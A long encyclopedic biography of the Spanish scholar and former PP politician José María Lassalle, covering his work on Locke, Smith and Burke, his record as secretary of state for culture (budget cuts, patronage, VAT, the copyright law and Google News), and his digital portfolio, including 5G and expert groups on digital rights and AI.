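# José María Lassalle: from Partido Popular politics to writing on digital power

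## Education and scholarship on Locke, Smith and Burke, to 2010

José María Lassalle Ruiz (born in Santander on 23 October 1966) is a Spanish scholar of liberal political thought and a former politician who now writes about digital power. He earned a doctorate in law with a thesis on the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, and in 2004 won a seat in Congress, the lower house of Spain's parliament. He was secretary of state for culture from December 2011 to November 2016, then secretary of state for the information society and digital agenda until June 2018.

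Lassalle's party was the Partido Popular (PP), Spain's main centre-right party, which governed under Mariano Rajoy from December 2011 to June 2018. A secretary of state in Spain ranks directly below a minister and runs one policy area inside a ministry. The minister proposes a name, the cabinet deliberates and the king signs the decree. Lassalle's first appointment followed this procedure and was published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, as *Real Decreto 1865/2011, de 23 de diciembre* (2011). *Real Decreto 505/2016, de 18 de noviembre* (2016) ended that appointment five years later, and *Real Decreto 516/2016, de 18 de noviembre* (2016) gave him the digital post on the same day. According to the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2018), his successor, Francisco Polo, was chosen on 15 June 2018.

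### Academic posts and the books on Locke

Lassalle began his academic career at the University of Cantabria, where he held research posts from 1996 to 2001. He received his doctorate in 1999 or 2000 (records differ). Jesús Ignacio Martínez García supervised his thesis, *John Locke y los fundamentos modernos de la propiedad* ("John Locke and the modern foundations of property"). Lassalle lectured at the Carlos III University of Madrid from 2001 to 2003 and directed the Fundación Carolina, a foundation tied to the foreign ministry, from 2003 to 2004. His subject at both Cantabria and Carlos III was the philosophy of law, according to his official biography in *Consejo de Ministros* (2011), the Ministerio de la Presidencia's bulletin on the cabinet meeting that appointed him. He also taught comparative political systems at two other institutions in Madrid, CEU and the Rey Juan Carlos University.

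Lassalle's academic specialism is Locke, on whom he published two long books before entering Congress. The first, published in 2001 under the title of his thesis, runs to 454 pages. The second, *Locke, liberalismo y propiedad* (2003), runs to 540 and was published by the research service of Spain's association of property registrars. He wrote about Adam Smith and Edmund Burke later, mainly in a single book of 2010, and none of his books is a study of Burke alone.

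*Persona y Derecho*, a journal of legal philosophy at the University of Navarra, reviewed both Locke books. Sánchez-de-Movellán (2002), in *J. Mª. Lassalle. John Locke y los fundamentos modernos de la propiedad*, welcomed the first because Spanish scholarship on Locke, though good, had produced no study of his theory of property, the centre of his thought. Santos (2004), in *J. Mª Lassalle. Locke, liberalismo y propiedad*, went through the second book's argument chapter by chapter.

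### Property that begins with conscience

Lassalle's reading starts from Locke's theory of knowledge rather than from land or money. Locke held that the mind begins blank and learns through the senses, moved by pleasure and pain. Learning takes effort, and Santos reports that Lassalle finds an "acquisitive logic" in it, by which a person works to make knowledge his own as he works to make things his own. The first thing a person acquires in this way is himself. He becomes aware that his thoughts and acts are his, and so he can answer for them. The Spanish word *conciencia* means both consciousness and conscience, and both meanings apply here.

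Lassalle describes ownership as spreading outward in concentric circles. A person who already owns his conscience comes to own his body, his life, his thoughts, his actions and finally the product of his labour, so property is a moral idea before it is an economic one.

For Locke, conscience gives a person access to natural law, which is God's law and whose basic rule is the preservation of humankind. Because God made each human being, each also has a duty to stay alive, which labour allows him to meet. An attack on property is therefore an attack on freedom of conscience, and an attack on freedom of conscience breaks natural law. A king who takes goods without consent commits the same kind of wrong as one who dictates belief. Locke derived a right to resist from this.

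Locke was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha*, which was published in 1680, decades after Filmer wrote it. Filmer claimed that God gave Adam authority over his descendants, and that kings hold the same fatherly authority and ultimately own the realm's property. Locke also drew on the Bible, but argued that God creates every person directly, so everyone is born free and equal, with the capacity to own property.

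Lassalle's moral reading of Locke is hardest to sustain where Locke explains why the initial equality does not last. Locke allowed for two sources of inequality, since some people cultivate their understanding and come closer to natural law, and some work harder. Money then removes the early limits on what anyone may hold, because coins do not rot and can be accumulated without waste. Santos reports that, in Lassalle's account, Locke moves from modest original holdings to a justification of unlimited acquisition, with land as a commodity like any other. Lassalle's defence is that Locke saw industriousness as the outward side of an upright character, and considered working for another man legitimate only where the subordination was not arbitrary or unjust. This defence explains why Locke approved of unequal fortunes better than it shows that the owners of great estates had earned them by virtue.

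People leave the state of nature and enter a contract because they quarrel over property. Political society keeps the supreme power, and government is its trustee, with powers lent by a majority. Society gives or refuses consent in Parliament.

Santos found the epilogue of the 2003 book its most unsettling part. In it, Lassalle uses novels to follow the Lockean owner forward in time. Defoe's Robinson Crusoe is the owner in his prime, mastering an island by his own labour. Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* shows him in decay, and Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* represents the moment when the welfare state began to subject property to the general interest. As the idea of the sovereign individual weakens, man no longer owns the land and becomes an object of dominion himself. Lassalle wrote this passage well before he held any digital post, and it is the part of his early work closest to his later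 argument about data as property.

### *Liberales* and the decade of 1678–1688

By 2010 Lassalle was a PP deputy, and *Liberales. Compromiso cívico con la virtud* ("Liberals: A Civic Commitment to Virtue") had a political as well as a historical purpose. Since the last decades of the twentieth century, academics in the United States and Europe had been reviving republicanism, the tradition running from ancient Rome through Renaissance Italy that ties liberty to civic virtue and the rule of law. Some offered it as an alternative to liberal democracy. Lassalle thought the academic left, lacking foundations after the Soviet collapse, had taken the tradition from liberals, who had let it go because they had come to see politics as a branch of economics. With a financial crisis under way, he wanted liberals to recover their own moral principles.

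He calls what they had lost "republican liberalism", meaning early liberalism understood as a doctrine of civic virtue and limited power as well as of markets and self-interest. He kept to the theme and wrote the prologue to the Spanish edition of Rosenblatt's *La historia olvidada del liberalismo*, a history of the words "liberal" and "liberalism" from ancient Rome to the present.

A review essay by Fernández Leost (2011), *Origen y consolidación del liberalismo político*, lays out the book's argument that liberalism came from an "intellectual mixing" of Italian civic humanism and English puritanism, which met in the idea of property. James I's advisers had claimed that subjects held property only by royal grant, which would have let the king tax without Parliament. The jurist Sir Edward Coke replied that the English had owned their goods by right since before the Norman conquest. In the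 1640s the Levellers, a democratic movement with a strong following in the parliamentary army, linked property to liberty of conscience. At the army's debates in Putney in 1647, Henry Ireton wanted to restrict the vote to men with a fixed holding of land. The Levellers answered with a right of property drawn from natural law.

Lassalle dates the "liberal moment" to 1678–1688, adapting a phrase from J. G. A. Pocock, the historian of republican thought. In those years the Earl of Shaftesbury and the whigs tried to bar Charles II's Catholic brother, the future James II, from the throne. Locke, who had met Shaftesbury by chance when standing in as a physician, became his confidant and gave the party its theory. The Commons tried and failed three times to pass an exclusion law. Charles dissolved Parliament in 1681, and a failed plot against his life sent Locke and other leading whigs into exile.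 The whigs won only when William of Orange took the throne in 1688 and Parliament passed the Bill of Rights a year later.

Fernández Leost also describes how the whigs campaigned, which fits poorly with civic virtue. In coffee houses and street pamphlets, they mainly claimed that the Pope, the Jesuits, the French crown and the king himself were plotting to hand England to Catholic absolutism. They also spread a rumour that Charles was preparing a coup. The threat was partly real, since Charles had secretly promised Louis XIV that he would convert to Catholicism, but the campaign was meant to alarm the Protestant majority, and the liberty of conscience it defended did not readily extend to Catholics.

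### Smith as a critic of business

Lassalle's thesis is harder to defend for the eighteenth century, when the whigs governed for almost fifty years, public debt tied ministers to financiers, and the South Sea Bubble ruined investors in a company that had taken on part of the government's debt. As Fernández Leost notes, to argue that republican liberalism survived all this, Lassalle has to refute both Pocock and C. B. Macpherson, the political theorist who read Locke as a spokesman for capitalist accumulation. He does so by turning to "old whigs" who attacked their own party's corruption in the name of its founding principles, such as John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon, who wrote *Cato's Letters* in the early 1720s. In Lassalle's view, Bernard Mandeville's claim that private vices produce public benefits had no real effect on eighteenth-century liberals, but twentieth-century liberals adopted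 it and so emptied the tradition of its moral content.

Adam Smith is the test case because those later liberals treated him as the theorist of self-interest. Lassalle reads *The Wealth of Nations* through Smith's earlier *Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Smith wrote there that people have selfish impulses but also feel sympathy, and that they can step outside themselves and judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. Conscience grows out of this habit, and a virtuous person follows the spectator's judgment. The desire to better one's condition lies between selfishness and virtue, and it leads people to trade. Trade brings prosperity, so an impulse that is only half virtuous serves the common good. Lassalle therefore considers the two books consistent and rejects the old German thesis of an "Adam Smith problem", a contradiction between the moralist and the economist.

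Smith observed that merchants and manufacturers want laws that favour them and limit competition, and that their interest in a higher rate of profit may not match the public's interest in national wealth. Left alone, they try to take the place of the state. Government therefore had to control them, and in Smith's time this was more pressing than guarding against a return of absolutism. Lassalle still does not present Smith as an advocate of state intervention. The state's job is to guarantee a free market through fair and trustworthy law, and to pay for public instruction out of taxes, which Smith described as a mark of liberty, not slavery.

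Adam Ferguson, another Scot in the book, also approved of commerce, but less confidently, because he thought that the division of labour weakened civic virtue and the bonds between citizens. Fernández Leost credits him with introducing a concern about modernisation that liberal conservatives later took up.

### Burke, last whig and first tory

Lassalle compares Edmund Burke, the last of the three thinkers, with Locke because each entered politics through a whig patron, Shaftesbury for Locke and the Marquess of Rockingham for Burke, and developed the patron's cause into a body of thought. Burke first campaigned against corruption. *Thoughts on the Cause of the Present Discontents* (1770) called for a moral renewal of the parties. His work on a committee investigating British conduct in India later convinced him that a company left to itself could destroy the liberty of those under it, a view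 clearly indebted to Smith.

The French Revolution then separated Burke from his party. Charles James Fox, the whig leader, welcomed it, while Burke sided with the sceptical prime minister, William Pitt the Younger. Lassalle therefore calls Burke "the last whig and the first tory". In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke objected that the revolutionaries had swept away inherited institutions, ignored moderates such as Turgot who were trying to reform them, and treated politics as a kind of geometry, deducing everything from abstract principles. The American revolutionaries had avoided this fault by building on what history had taught them. Lassalle concludes that the *Reflections* is a prudent work, not a reactionary one, in which Burke warns that institutions will not last unless they are rooted in tested practice.

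Like Lassalle, Rivera García treats Burke as a whig who defended principles that nineteenth-century liberals would develop. But in *El enemigo de la metafísica revolucionaria* he finds historicist, reactionary and liberal elements combined in Burke's thought, and he points out that Burke's attack on the Revolution and praise of the traditional constitution gave later counter-revolutionaries many of their arguments. Lassalle's verdict holds up as an account of what Burke was trying to do, but it leaves out much of how readers could use Burke's ideas.

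Including Burke also makes the book less unified. Locke founded politics on natural law and a contract. Smith thought the contract unnecessary because a nation's history already explains its government, and Burke distrusted natural law as a guide to politics. The three men are united more by their opposition to arbitrary and corrupt power, in a king or a company, than by a shared philosophical foundation.

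### Two objections

David Ramos Delgado published an eighteen-page review of *Liberales* in the Spanish parliament's journal, the *Revista de las Cortes Generales*, in 2011. Fernández Leost raised the objections that bear most directly on republican liberalism. He admired the book's history but doubted how much of republicanism liberals could claim. In terms he borrows from the political scientist David Held, republicans have long divided between those who want institutions to protect citizens from power and those who want citizens to develop themselves by taking part in it. Locke, Burke and Lassalle belong to the first group and Rousseau to the second. Following Jürgen Habermas, Fernández Leost argues that the left has an equally good claim to the tradition, because a doctrine that puts the common good first may in the end subordinate the individual to society, provided the individual has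 a real share in governing it.

Writers on the left also claimed Smith. Rebelión, a left-wing website, ran an interview about *La ciudad en llamas*, a book whose subtitle refers to the continuing relevance of Smith's "commercial republicanism". According to the interview, the left loses by treating markets as foreign to it, since it objects only to capitalist markets, and Smith has much to teach an emancipatory programme. Lassalle can show that early liberals used republican language, which is a strong answer to liberals who care only for markets, but it does little to answer socialists who have read the same passages of Smith.

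Lassalle traces liberalism to Calvinist and puritan sources in such detail that a reader could take it for a Protestant creed. Fernández Leost's second objection is that the book lacks even a brief reference to the Spanish liberals who wrote the Cádiz constitution of 1812 and saw no conflict with their Catholic inheritance. The omission is odd in a book by a Spanish deputy with a message for Spanish liberals. But the Cádiz constitution would have fitted Lassalle's thesis poorly, because his account of property starts from a free conscience. Although the constitution limited the king and protected property, it also made Catholicism the perpetual religion of the nation and banned the practice of any other.

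## Parliament and the culture portfolio, 2004–2016

Lassalle first stood for Congress in March 2004, third on the PP's list of five candidates for Cantabria, and won a seat although the party lost the election to the socialists (PSOE). He was second on the list in 2008, 2011, 2015 and 2016 and kept the seat each time. He became the PP's culture spokesman in Congress and an adviser to Rajoy, who had led the party since 2004.

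He was also one of the party's thinkers, and had edited a volume on the liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin for FAES, the PP's think tank. A month before the 2008 election, the opinion piece *Paradoja de la esperanza* (2008) said it was laughable to look for Berlin's influence on Rajoy or on José María Aznar, prime minister until 2004. It allowed that Lassalle might be a sincere follower of Berlin, but said his party was not liberal in ideas, culture or economics.

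### The Valencia congress of 2008

The PP lost again on 9 March 2008, and Rajoy announced within days that he would stay on as leader. According to the US Embassy in Madrid's cable *Spain: Turmoil Within the Partido Popular* (2008), he then softened the party's tone, eased out two senior figures, Eduardo Zaplana and Ángel Acebes, and tried to reduce the influence of Aznar, who had chosen Rajoy as his successor in 2003. On 7 April Esperanza Aguirre, president of the Madrid region, refused to rule out a challenge at the party congress due in Valencia in June.

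Rajoy's worst moment came on 12 May, when María San Gil, the PP's leader in the Basque Country, left the committee drafting the paper that would set the party's political line. Two days later, as Gastaminza (2008) reported in *Basque leader threatens to step down as PP crisis deepens*, she said she felt deceived by a change of policy that abandoned the party's principles. Aguirre and Acebes supported her.

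According to press accounts, Lassalle contributed to the political paper and wrote newspaper articles at the time opposing a harder market liberalism. Neither the embassy nor Gastaminza mentions him, and his influence on the wording is hard to judge.

The dispute was partly about the nation and partly about the market. Aznar (2008), in *XVI Congreso del Partido Popular*, made the national case to delegates on 21 June. He offered Rajoy "responsible" support and praised San Gil by name, but rejected the idea that the party needed to move to the centre, where in his view it had stood since 1989. He said it should be an alternative to socialism, not to itself. He accepted the regional autonomy in the constitution but warned against a disguised confederation, and he complained that some people were being denied schooling in Spanish.

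Aguirre later gave the market liberals' side in *El agotamiento del modelo de 1990*, a chapter of her memoir (Aguirre, 2016). In a speech at Elche before the congress, Rajoy had described the PP as moderate and open and said that anyone who wanted to go to a liberal or a conservative party should go. Aguirre, who had joined the PP from the small Liberal Party in the late 1980s, writes that she felt the ground vanish beneath her feet. In her account, the party and FAES spent the early 1990s preparing liberal policies in every field, then stopped renewing them and accepted the socialist premise that higher spending means better services. She argues that politicians who move to the centre let their opponents decide where it is, whereas Margaret Thatcher moved the centre itself. Yet Aguirre dates the stagnation from Aznar's first government, so it is hard to blame on Rajoy's change of course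 in 2008.

Lassalle shared Aguirre's belief that a party needs ideas but wanted different ones. His republican liberalism, which he set out at length two years later, put civic virtue and limits on power ahead of a smaller state. Lassalle, a scholar of liberalism, was advising Rajoy, who had just told liberals they were free to leave the party. Their positions are compatible if Rajoy meant only doctrinaire liberals, but he did not make that distinction in his speech.

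*Continuidad y cambio en los partidos políticos*, a 2008 comment in the journal *Razón y Fe*, compared parties to religions that demand an unchanging creed and condemn anyone who introduces anything new. In the end no rival stood against Rajoy. He won 2,187 votes, and 409 delegates, about 16%, cast blank ballots. The embassy had doubted he could survive further defeats, but he won an absolute majority in November 2011.

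### The culture post and the "sustainable" model

Rajoy merged the culture ministry into a larger one for education, culture and sport under José Ignacio Wert. According to IFACCA (2011), the international federation of arts councils, Wert denied at Lassalle's swearing-in that the merger showed a loss of interest in culture and said it would simplify government. Lassalle promised to seek understanding with every part of the sector. He was responsible for state museums, libraries and funding for film and the performing arts, and his department prepared cultural legislation. Cristóbal Montoro's finance ministry controlled tax rates, which limited much of what Lassalle could deliver.

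In October 2012, Lassalle presented the next year's budget to the culture committee and gave his diagnosis of Spanish cultural policy (Congreso de los Diputados, 2012). He credited the socialist ministers who since the 1980s had built a dense network of museums, libraries and theatres and brought culture to people who had lived without it. But he said they had relied almost entirely on public money. Administrations had also planned buildings around elections, with no lasting use for them, and had awarded "named" grants, which go to a recipient written into the budget rather than to the winner of an open competition. The law treats such grants as exceptional, but they had become routine, against the advice of the state's own auditors, and Lassalle said they bred clientelism.

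Lassalle wanted to award grants by competition and use tax incentives to attract private money. *The Secretary of State for Culture reaffirms its commitment to the change* (Ministerio de Educación, Cultura y Deporte, 2013) called this a "sustainable cultural model". He also wanted cultural businesses to export more and find new ways to earn money. The ministry listed three main bills, on patronage, copyright and the National Library. Parliament passed the copyright law in 2014 and the library law in 2015.

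The new model arrived together with deep cuts. The state's culture budget for 2012 was €647.4 million, 27.7% less than the year before. Lassalle argued that the state could not be held solely responsible for the collapse, because it accounted for only 16% of public spending on culture, against 29% for the regions and 55% for town councils. Others had cut as well:

| Administration | Culture budget, 2012 (€ million) | Change on 2011 |
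|---|---|---|
| Spanish state | 647.4 | −27.7% |
| Catalonia | 301.5 | −22% |
| Andalusia | 214.1 | −39% |
| Barcelona city | 212.4 | −12% |
| Madrid region | 123.7 | −37% |
| Madrid city | 115.1 | −18% |
| Canary Islands | 81.4 | −42% |

He added that these seven budgets together came close to the €1.8 billion that the French culture ministry spent on culture alone. The comparison favoured Spain because it included several levels of Spanish government but left out spending by French cities and regions.

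Lassalle repeatedly told the committee that the cuts were not ideological. He called culture a "civic necessity" but said it had to give way to pensions, unemployment benefit and student grants. Pensions, unemployment benefit and interest on the debt took up 80% of the budget, so the savings had to come from the remaining 20%. He gave priority to protecting the large state institutions, including the Prado, the Reina Sofía and the National Library, and said that none of their programmes would be cancelled. The figures for other administrations support him on the size of the cuts, since parties with different politics were making them, but not on the move from subsidies to incentives. He described that move as his own road map, which the crisis had made more abrupt than he wished, and preferring private giving to public grants is a political choice.

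Two years later he announced the first increase of his term, a 4.3% rise in state spending on culture for 2015. He told the committee that this proved the government had never singled culture out (Congreso de los Diputados, 2014). The film institute's budget rose by 4.47% to €53.1 million, and the government found an extra €30 million to pay aid owed to films released in 2012. Producers received this aid two years after a film opened, and Lassalle wanted to pay it in advance, as neighbouring countries did. He also created a new line of support for bookshops and expanded electronic lending in public libraries. The increase was small compared with the 38% growth a budget needs to recover from a fall of 27.7%.

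The report *España: la cultura en tiempos de crisis* (2015) found that public support for culture was deteriorating in direct aid, subsidies between sectors and tax treatment. It blamed the regions and large cities as well as the central state, which partly supports Lassalle's defence. But it contrasted the decline with promises of a new model based on private patronage. It proposed keeping support for cultural diversity separate from industrial policy, with public administration in the lead.

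### The patronage law

Spain already had a law on tax relief for donations, Law 49/2002, passed under Aznar. In a talk in Seville, Esteve (2022) called it advanced for its time, because France had no such law until 2003. But he said it had since prompted endless requests for reform.

Lassalle first tried to change the patronage law while the PP was in opposition. On 2 December 2010 he and Soraya Sáenz de Santamaría, the PP's spokeswoman in Congress, signed the *Proposición de Ley de modificación de la Ley 49/2002* (2011). The bill drew heavily on the French law and proposed larger tax deductions for individuals and companies, as well as a national prize and an observatory to raise the standing of donors. The PSOE and the left-wing group IU-ICV voted it down in March 2011. Lassalle later complained that only the PP had supported it, and that even the Catalan nationalists of Convergència i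 Unió, who favoured patronage, had withheld their support.

After the 2011 election the PP could pass the bill alone, but lack of money became the obstacle. Lassalle admitted in October 2012 that falling revenue had stalled the incentive model too, because the state could not afford to give up more tax. Cutting grants saved money immediately, whereas new tax deductions would have reduced revenue, so the sector lost public support years before it got the tax relief meant to attract private support.

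In September 2014 Lassalle confirmed that there would be no separate patronage law. He said its content would be split between the government's tax reform and a law on foundations that the justice ministry was preparing (La Razón, 2014). When asked whether patronage would get a law with its own name, he treated the question as a dispute about labels.

More than the label was lost, although the tax reform of November 2014 improved the terms for donors. Individuals had been able to deduct 25% of a donation from their income tax. Once the reform was fully in force, they could deduct 75% of the first €150 and 30% of anything above it, with a little more for repeat donors. Companies kept their 35% deduction, rising to 40% if they went on giving to the same body. Small donors gained most, while large donors still got far less than in France, where individuals could deduct 66% and companies 60%.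 The foundations bill never became law.

### VAT on culture

In July 2012 the cabinet raised value added tax by decree, as part of an emergency package to reduce the deficit. From 1 September the general rate rose from 18% to 21% and the reduced rate from 8% to 10%. Cinema, theatre and concert tickets moved from the reduced rate to the general one, so the tax on them rose from 8% to 21%. A ticket costing €10 before tax went from €10.80 to €12.10 if the venue passed on the whole increase. Printed books stayed at 4%.

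The cabinet and the finance ministry decided on the increase. Lassalle could argue for a lower rate but could not set one. He was asking theatres and producers to rely less on grants and more on their own earnings, and the increase worked against that policy because the state now took more from each ticket.

The sector campaigned against the rate for the rest of his term. *¿Y de lo nuestro, qué?* (2014), an opinion piece in La Marea, complained that the annual debate on the state of the nation had dealt with taxation at length without mentioning cultural VAT. It noted that culture accounted for about 3% of Spain's GDP, more than energy, and close to half a million jobs. It also criticised cuts by the Catalan government and town councils, as Lassalle had.

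The cabinet lowered the VAT rate on some sales of art to 10% in January 2014 but left tickets at 21%. In September 2016 Íñigo Méndez de Vigo, who had replaced Wert the year before, said the aim was to lower the rate, but only once the accounts balanced, as Estrella Digital (2016) reported in *Méndez de Vigo dice que bajará el IVA pero "cuando se pueda"*. The government cut the rate to 10% for live performances in 2017 and for cinema in 2018, after Lassalle left the culture post.

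### The 2014 copyright law and Google News

Congress gave final approval to the copyright reform on 30 October 2014, and it became Law 21/2014 on 4 November. The reform came from Wert's ministry, and Lassalle's department had listed it as a priority since early 2013. It increased penalties for websites that persistently infringed copyright, but its best-known clause concerned news aggregators, which gather headlines and short extracts from many publications and link to them.

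Under the clause, aggregators could reproduce short extracts of news without permission but had to pay publishers "equitable compensation", which a collecting society would gather and distribute. Aggregators still needed permission to use photographs. Search engines did not have to pay for ordinary results if they showed only what a search required and linked to the source. Newspaper publishers had pressed for the fee, arguing that aggregators profited from their work.

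Publishers could not waive the payment, unlike in Germany, where a 2013 law let them license their extracts for free. In autumn 2014 the largest German publishers gave Google a free licence because they depended on the traffic it sent them. The Spanish rule prevented this, but it also bound smaller publishers and websites that wanted aggregators to carry their extracts for free. Spain's competition authority had objected to the fee while the bill was going through, pointing out that publishers who did not want to appear on an aggregator could already block it by technical means.

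Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and Google said paying for extracts would make the service unsustainable. It closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect, and removed Spanish publishers from its other editions. The newspaper publishers' association, which had wanted the fee, then asked the authorities to intervene because of Google's dominant position. Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after a new copyright decree allowed publishers to negotiate with Google directly.

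The government had assumed that Google would rather pay than leave. It could impose the fee but could not make Google stay, and Google could do without a free service more easily than many publishers could do without the readers it sent them. The dispute was the clearest clash between the Spanish state and a large technology company during Lassalle's years in charge of culture.

Another part of the reform failed in court. The government had abolished the levy on copying devices in December 2011 and used the state budget to compensate authors for private copying. The 2014 law kept this arrangement. In June 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the scheme because it did not ensure that the people who made private copies bore the cost. That November, Spain's Supreme Court annulled the decree on the payments.

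### Leaving culture and Congress

By July 2016 the sector's demands had changed little. The *Decálogo* (2016), a list of ten proposals, included a separate ministry of culture with an adequate budget, lower VAT, a copyright law that protected authors and performers, and a statute covering artists' taxes and employment rights. A separate ministry would have undone the merger that Wert had defended in 2011, and the sector wanted a new copyright law less than two years after the government had passed one.

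Fernando Benzo took over the culture post when Lassalle moved to the digital portfolio in November 2016. In December Lassalle gave up his seat in Congress, which passed to Diego Movellán.

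## The digital portfolio and the exit from politics, 2016–2018

Lassalle moved to the digital post in November 2016, replacing Víctor Calvo-Sotelo. His new ministry was two weeks old. Rajoy had created it at the start of his second term to combine energy, tourism and digital policy under Álvaro Nadal. According to the trade publication Digital AV Magazine (2016), Lassalle's main task was to renew Spain's 2013 digital agenda, the government's plan for broadband, online services and digital skills, so that the country could meet the European Union's targets for 2020.

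Under *Real Decreto 903/2017* (2017), which reorganised the ministry, the office proposed rules for telecommunications, broadcasting and internet services, managed radio frequencies, licensed national broadcasters and could inspect and fine companies in these fields. It also handled European regional funds for digital projects and oversaw two public bodies: Red.es, which ran digital programmes for the government, and INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute.

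It had much less power over what companies did with data. Spain's data protection agency handled complaints about personal data, and the competition authority handled questions of market power. Both were independent of the ministry, so Lassalle could do little more on these subjects than open debates and draft proposals.

### A strategy that stayed in draft

Lassalle announced a new digital strategy in Santander in June 2017, as the technology trade association DigitalES recalled in its *Respuesta a la consulta pública sobre el Plan Nacional de 5G*. The ministry's *Consulta pública sobre la Estrategia Digital para una España Inteligente* divided the strategy into five parts: the data economy, the digitisation of business, "smart regulation", infrastructure, and citizenship and employment. The document was mostly about growth, but described the large platforms as arbiters of the digital economy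 and raised the question of whether Spain needed new rules on who owns, stores and uses data.

The consultation ran from 28 July to 30 September 2017 and drew 109 replies, which the ministry summarised in *Resultados preliminares de la consulta pública sobre la Estrategia Digital*. About half of the respondents approved of the proposed structure and 31% wanted a rethink. Asked about the problems that data raised, 83% picked the rules on its flow, storage and protection, 76% privacy and 75% ownership. Most preferred "co-regulation", in which companies and public authorities share rule-making, and only 28% chose self-regulation. Yet 59% called existing rules an obstacle to new technology. Companies sent 38% of the replies and private individuals only 13%, so the figures reflect the views of organised interests better than those of the public.

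The expected completion date for the strategy kept changing. In its country profile, the European Commission (2017) expected a new agenda "in the near future". In September 2017 José Manuel Leceta, the head of Red.es, promised it for early 2018 (Newsbook, 2017). On 16 February 2018 the cabinet created a working group of nine ministries and the prime minister's economic office, with Lassalle as chair, to write a plan for digitising the economy. The plan was to form part of the strategy, which officials were still drafting (*Creation of the Interministerial Working Group for the Digital Transformation*, 2018).

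The strategy, Lassalle's central task, was unfinished when Rajoy's government fell. He had been in the job for about eighteen months, in a government without a majority. The European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index 2019, Country Report Spain* (2019) still dated Spain's current digital agenda to 2013, and the Commission did so again in 2020. A later government replaced that agenda with *España Digital 2025* in July 2020.

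### 5G and broadband

The work on networks went much further. After a consultation in July 2017, the ministry published its *5G National Plan* for 2018–2020 on 1 December. The plan was meant to have Spain ready for 5G, then the next generation of mobile technology, by the time it reached the market.

In February 2018 the cabinet authorised Red.es to award €20 million to two 5G pilot projects, as the ministry announced in *El Gobierno aprueba la convocatoria de dos proyectos piloto de tecnología 5G* (2018). Applicants had to build early networks, test new ways of managing them and develop practical uses for them. Lassalle signed the resolution that opened the necessary frequencies.

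The ministry then called the auction for commercial 5G and set out the terms in *Agenda Digital convoca la subasta de la banda de frecuencias* (2018). It offered 200 MHz of spectrum in 40 blocks at a starting price of €2.5 million each, or €100 million in all. Licences would last twenty years, and winners could spread their payments over the whole period, which left them more money to build networks. No operator could hold more than 120 MHz across the wider band. The ministry published the call on 25 May 2018, the day the PSOE tabled its motion of no confidence in Rajoy. The bidding took place in July under the next government and raised about €438 million.

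Public support for rural broadband rose by 58% in 2017 to €100 million, according to the European Commission's *Índice de la Economía y la Sociedad Digitales (DESI) 2018* (2018). The programme, which dated from 2013, paid for networks where no company planned to build one within three years. Spain rose from twelfth to tenth of the 28 member states in the Commission's index. Fibre already reached about 84% of the population, but only 55% of people had basic digital skills, slightly below the EU average. Much of Spain's good result came from years of earlier investment in fibre and online government, so Lassalle can take only part of the credit.

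### Expert groups on rights and artificial intelligence

Nadal chaired the first meeting of a working group on citizens' digital rights on 28 March 2017, with Lassalle present. According to the ministry's announcement, *Constituido el Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos* (2017), the group's seven members had three tasks for the year: to assess how well the law protected citizens online, to promote an open debate and to contribute to European policy. These tasks covered privacy, free expression, copyright, the right to be forgotten and the protection of children.

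The members were three law professors (José Luis Piñar, Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo and Ricard Martínez), Diego Naranjo of the campaign network European Digital Rights, Miguel Pérez Subías and Ofelia Tejerina from two Spanish internet users' associations, and Christoph Steck of the telecoms company Telefónica. esmartcity.es (2017) listed their affiliations in its coverage of the group's conference at the Reina Sofía museum on 30 May. Lassalle gave the welcoming speech. According to the programme, *Digital Rights of Citizens* (2017), the opening session discussed whether digital life creates new rights or only carries existing ones over to the internet. Some respondents to the strategy consultation hoped that the group would prepare the ground for a "Digital Constitution".

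Spain instead got a list of digital rights through its data protection law. The bill that Rajoy's government sent to Congress in November 2017 did not contain one. Deputies added it as a new Title X, and the law passed in December 2018, six months after Lassalle left office. The title covers working life, the media and the protection of minors, among other matters. In 2020 the government appointed a new expert group to write a separate charter of digital rights that would also cover artificial intelligence, as esmartcity.es (2020) reported.

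On 14 November 2017, Lassalle presented the nine members of the group on artificial intelligence and big data, and the ministry named them in *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017). Elena Alfaro worked at the bank BBVA, Elena Gil at Telefónica, and Nuria Oliver at the Vodafone Institute and the Data-Pop Alliance. Lorena Jaume-Palasí came from AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, and Miguel Luengo-Oroz from the United Nations. The others were Asunción Gómez, Andrés Pedreño, Javier Plaza and Eduardo Vázquez de Castro, all from Spanish universities.

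They had six months to write a white paper on the social, legal and ethical effects of these technologies in companies and public administration. The government planned to use it to write an ethical code for public bodies' use of data and a code of good practice for business. The deadline was mid-May 2018, about two weeks before the government fell. The University of Valencia's science park, PCUV, later advertised an ebook led by Pedreño and Plaza. Its *Presentation of the ebook 'Big Data and Artificial Intelligence'* described the white paper as still a draft without a publication date. Spain's next official text on the subject was the *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), a research strategy that the science ministry wrote with its own working group.

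### *Contra el populismo*

Lassalle published *Contra el populismo* ("Against Populism") in 2017, while in office. In its subtitle, he calls populism a "postmodern totalitarianism". The Hay Festival held a discussion of the book with the journalists Enric Juliana and Juan Cruz, and presented the book as an attack on both right-wing and left-wing populism across Europe.

The book starts from a loss of confidence. *Un liberalismo para el siglo xxi* (2022), a review of three of Lassalle's books, quotes the book's description of populism as an anxious experience that pushes the West into "a collective neurosis of fear and resentment". Lassalle traces the fear to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the resentment to the financial crisis of 2008. In the 1990s politicians had promised that deregulated markets would bring prosperity to everyone. The crisis showed that this promise was false, and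 middle-class people felt robbed of the security that earlier generations had won since the Second World War. Younger people in insecure work had never had that security. Lassalle calls the resulting public an "emotional proletariat".

A populist leader then turns these people's private frustration into a collective grievance against the elites, or the "caste", and casts anyone who defends existing institutions as an enemy of the people. For Lassalle, this changes what "people" means. In the Atlantic revolutions of the eighteenth century, the people were the sum of the citizens, who made the law and obeyed it. Populists address the people as a victim with a right to revenge. They try to build a permanent majority around a leader and govern by plebiscite, in a closed society where feelings matter more than facts.

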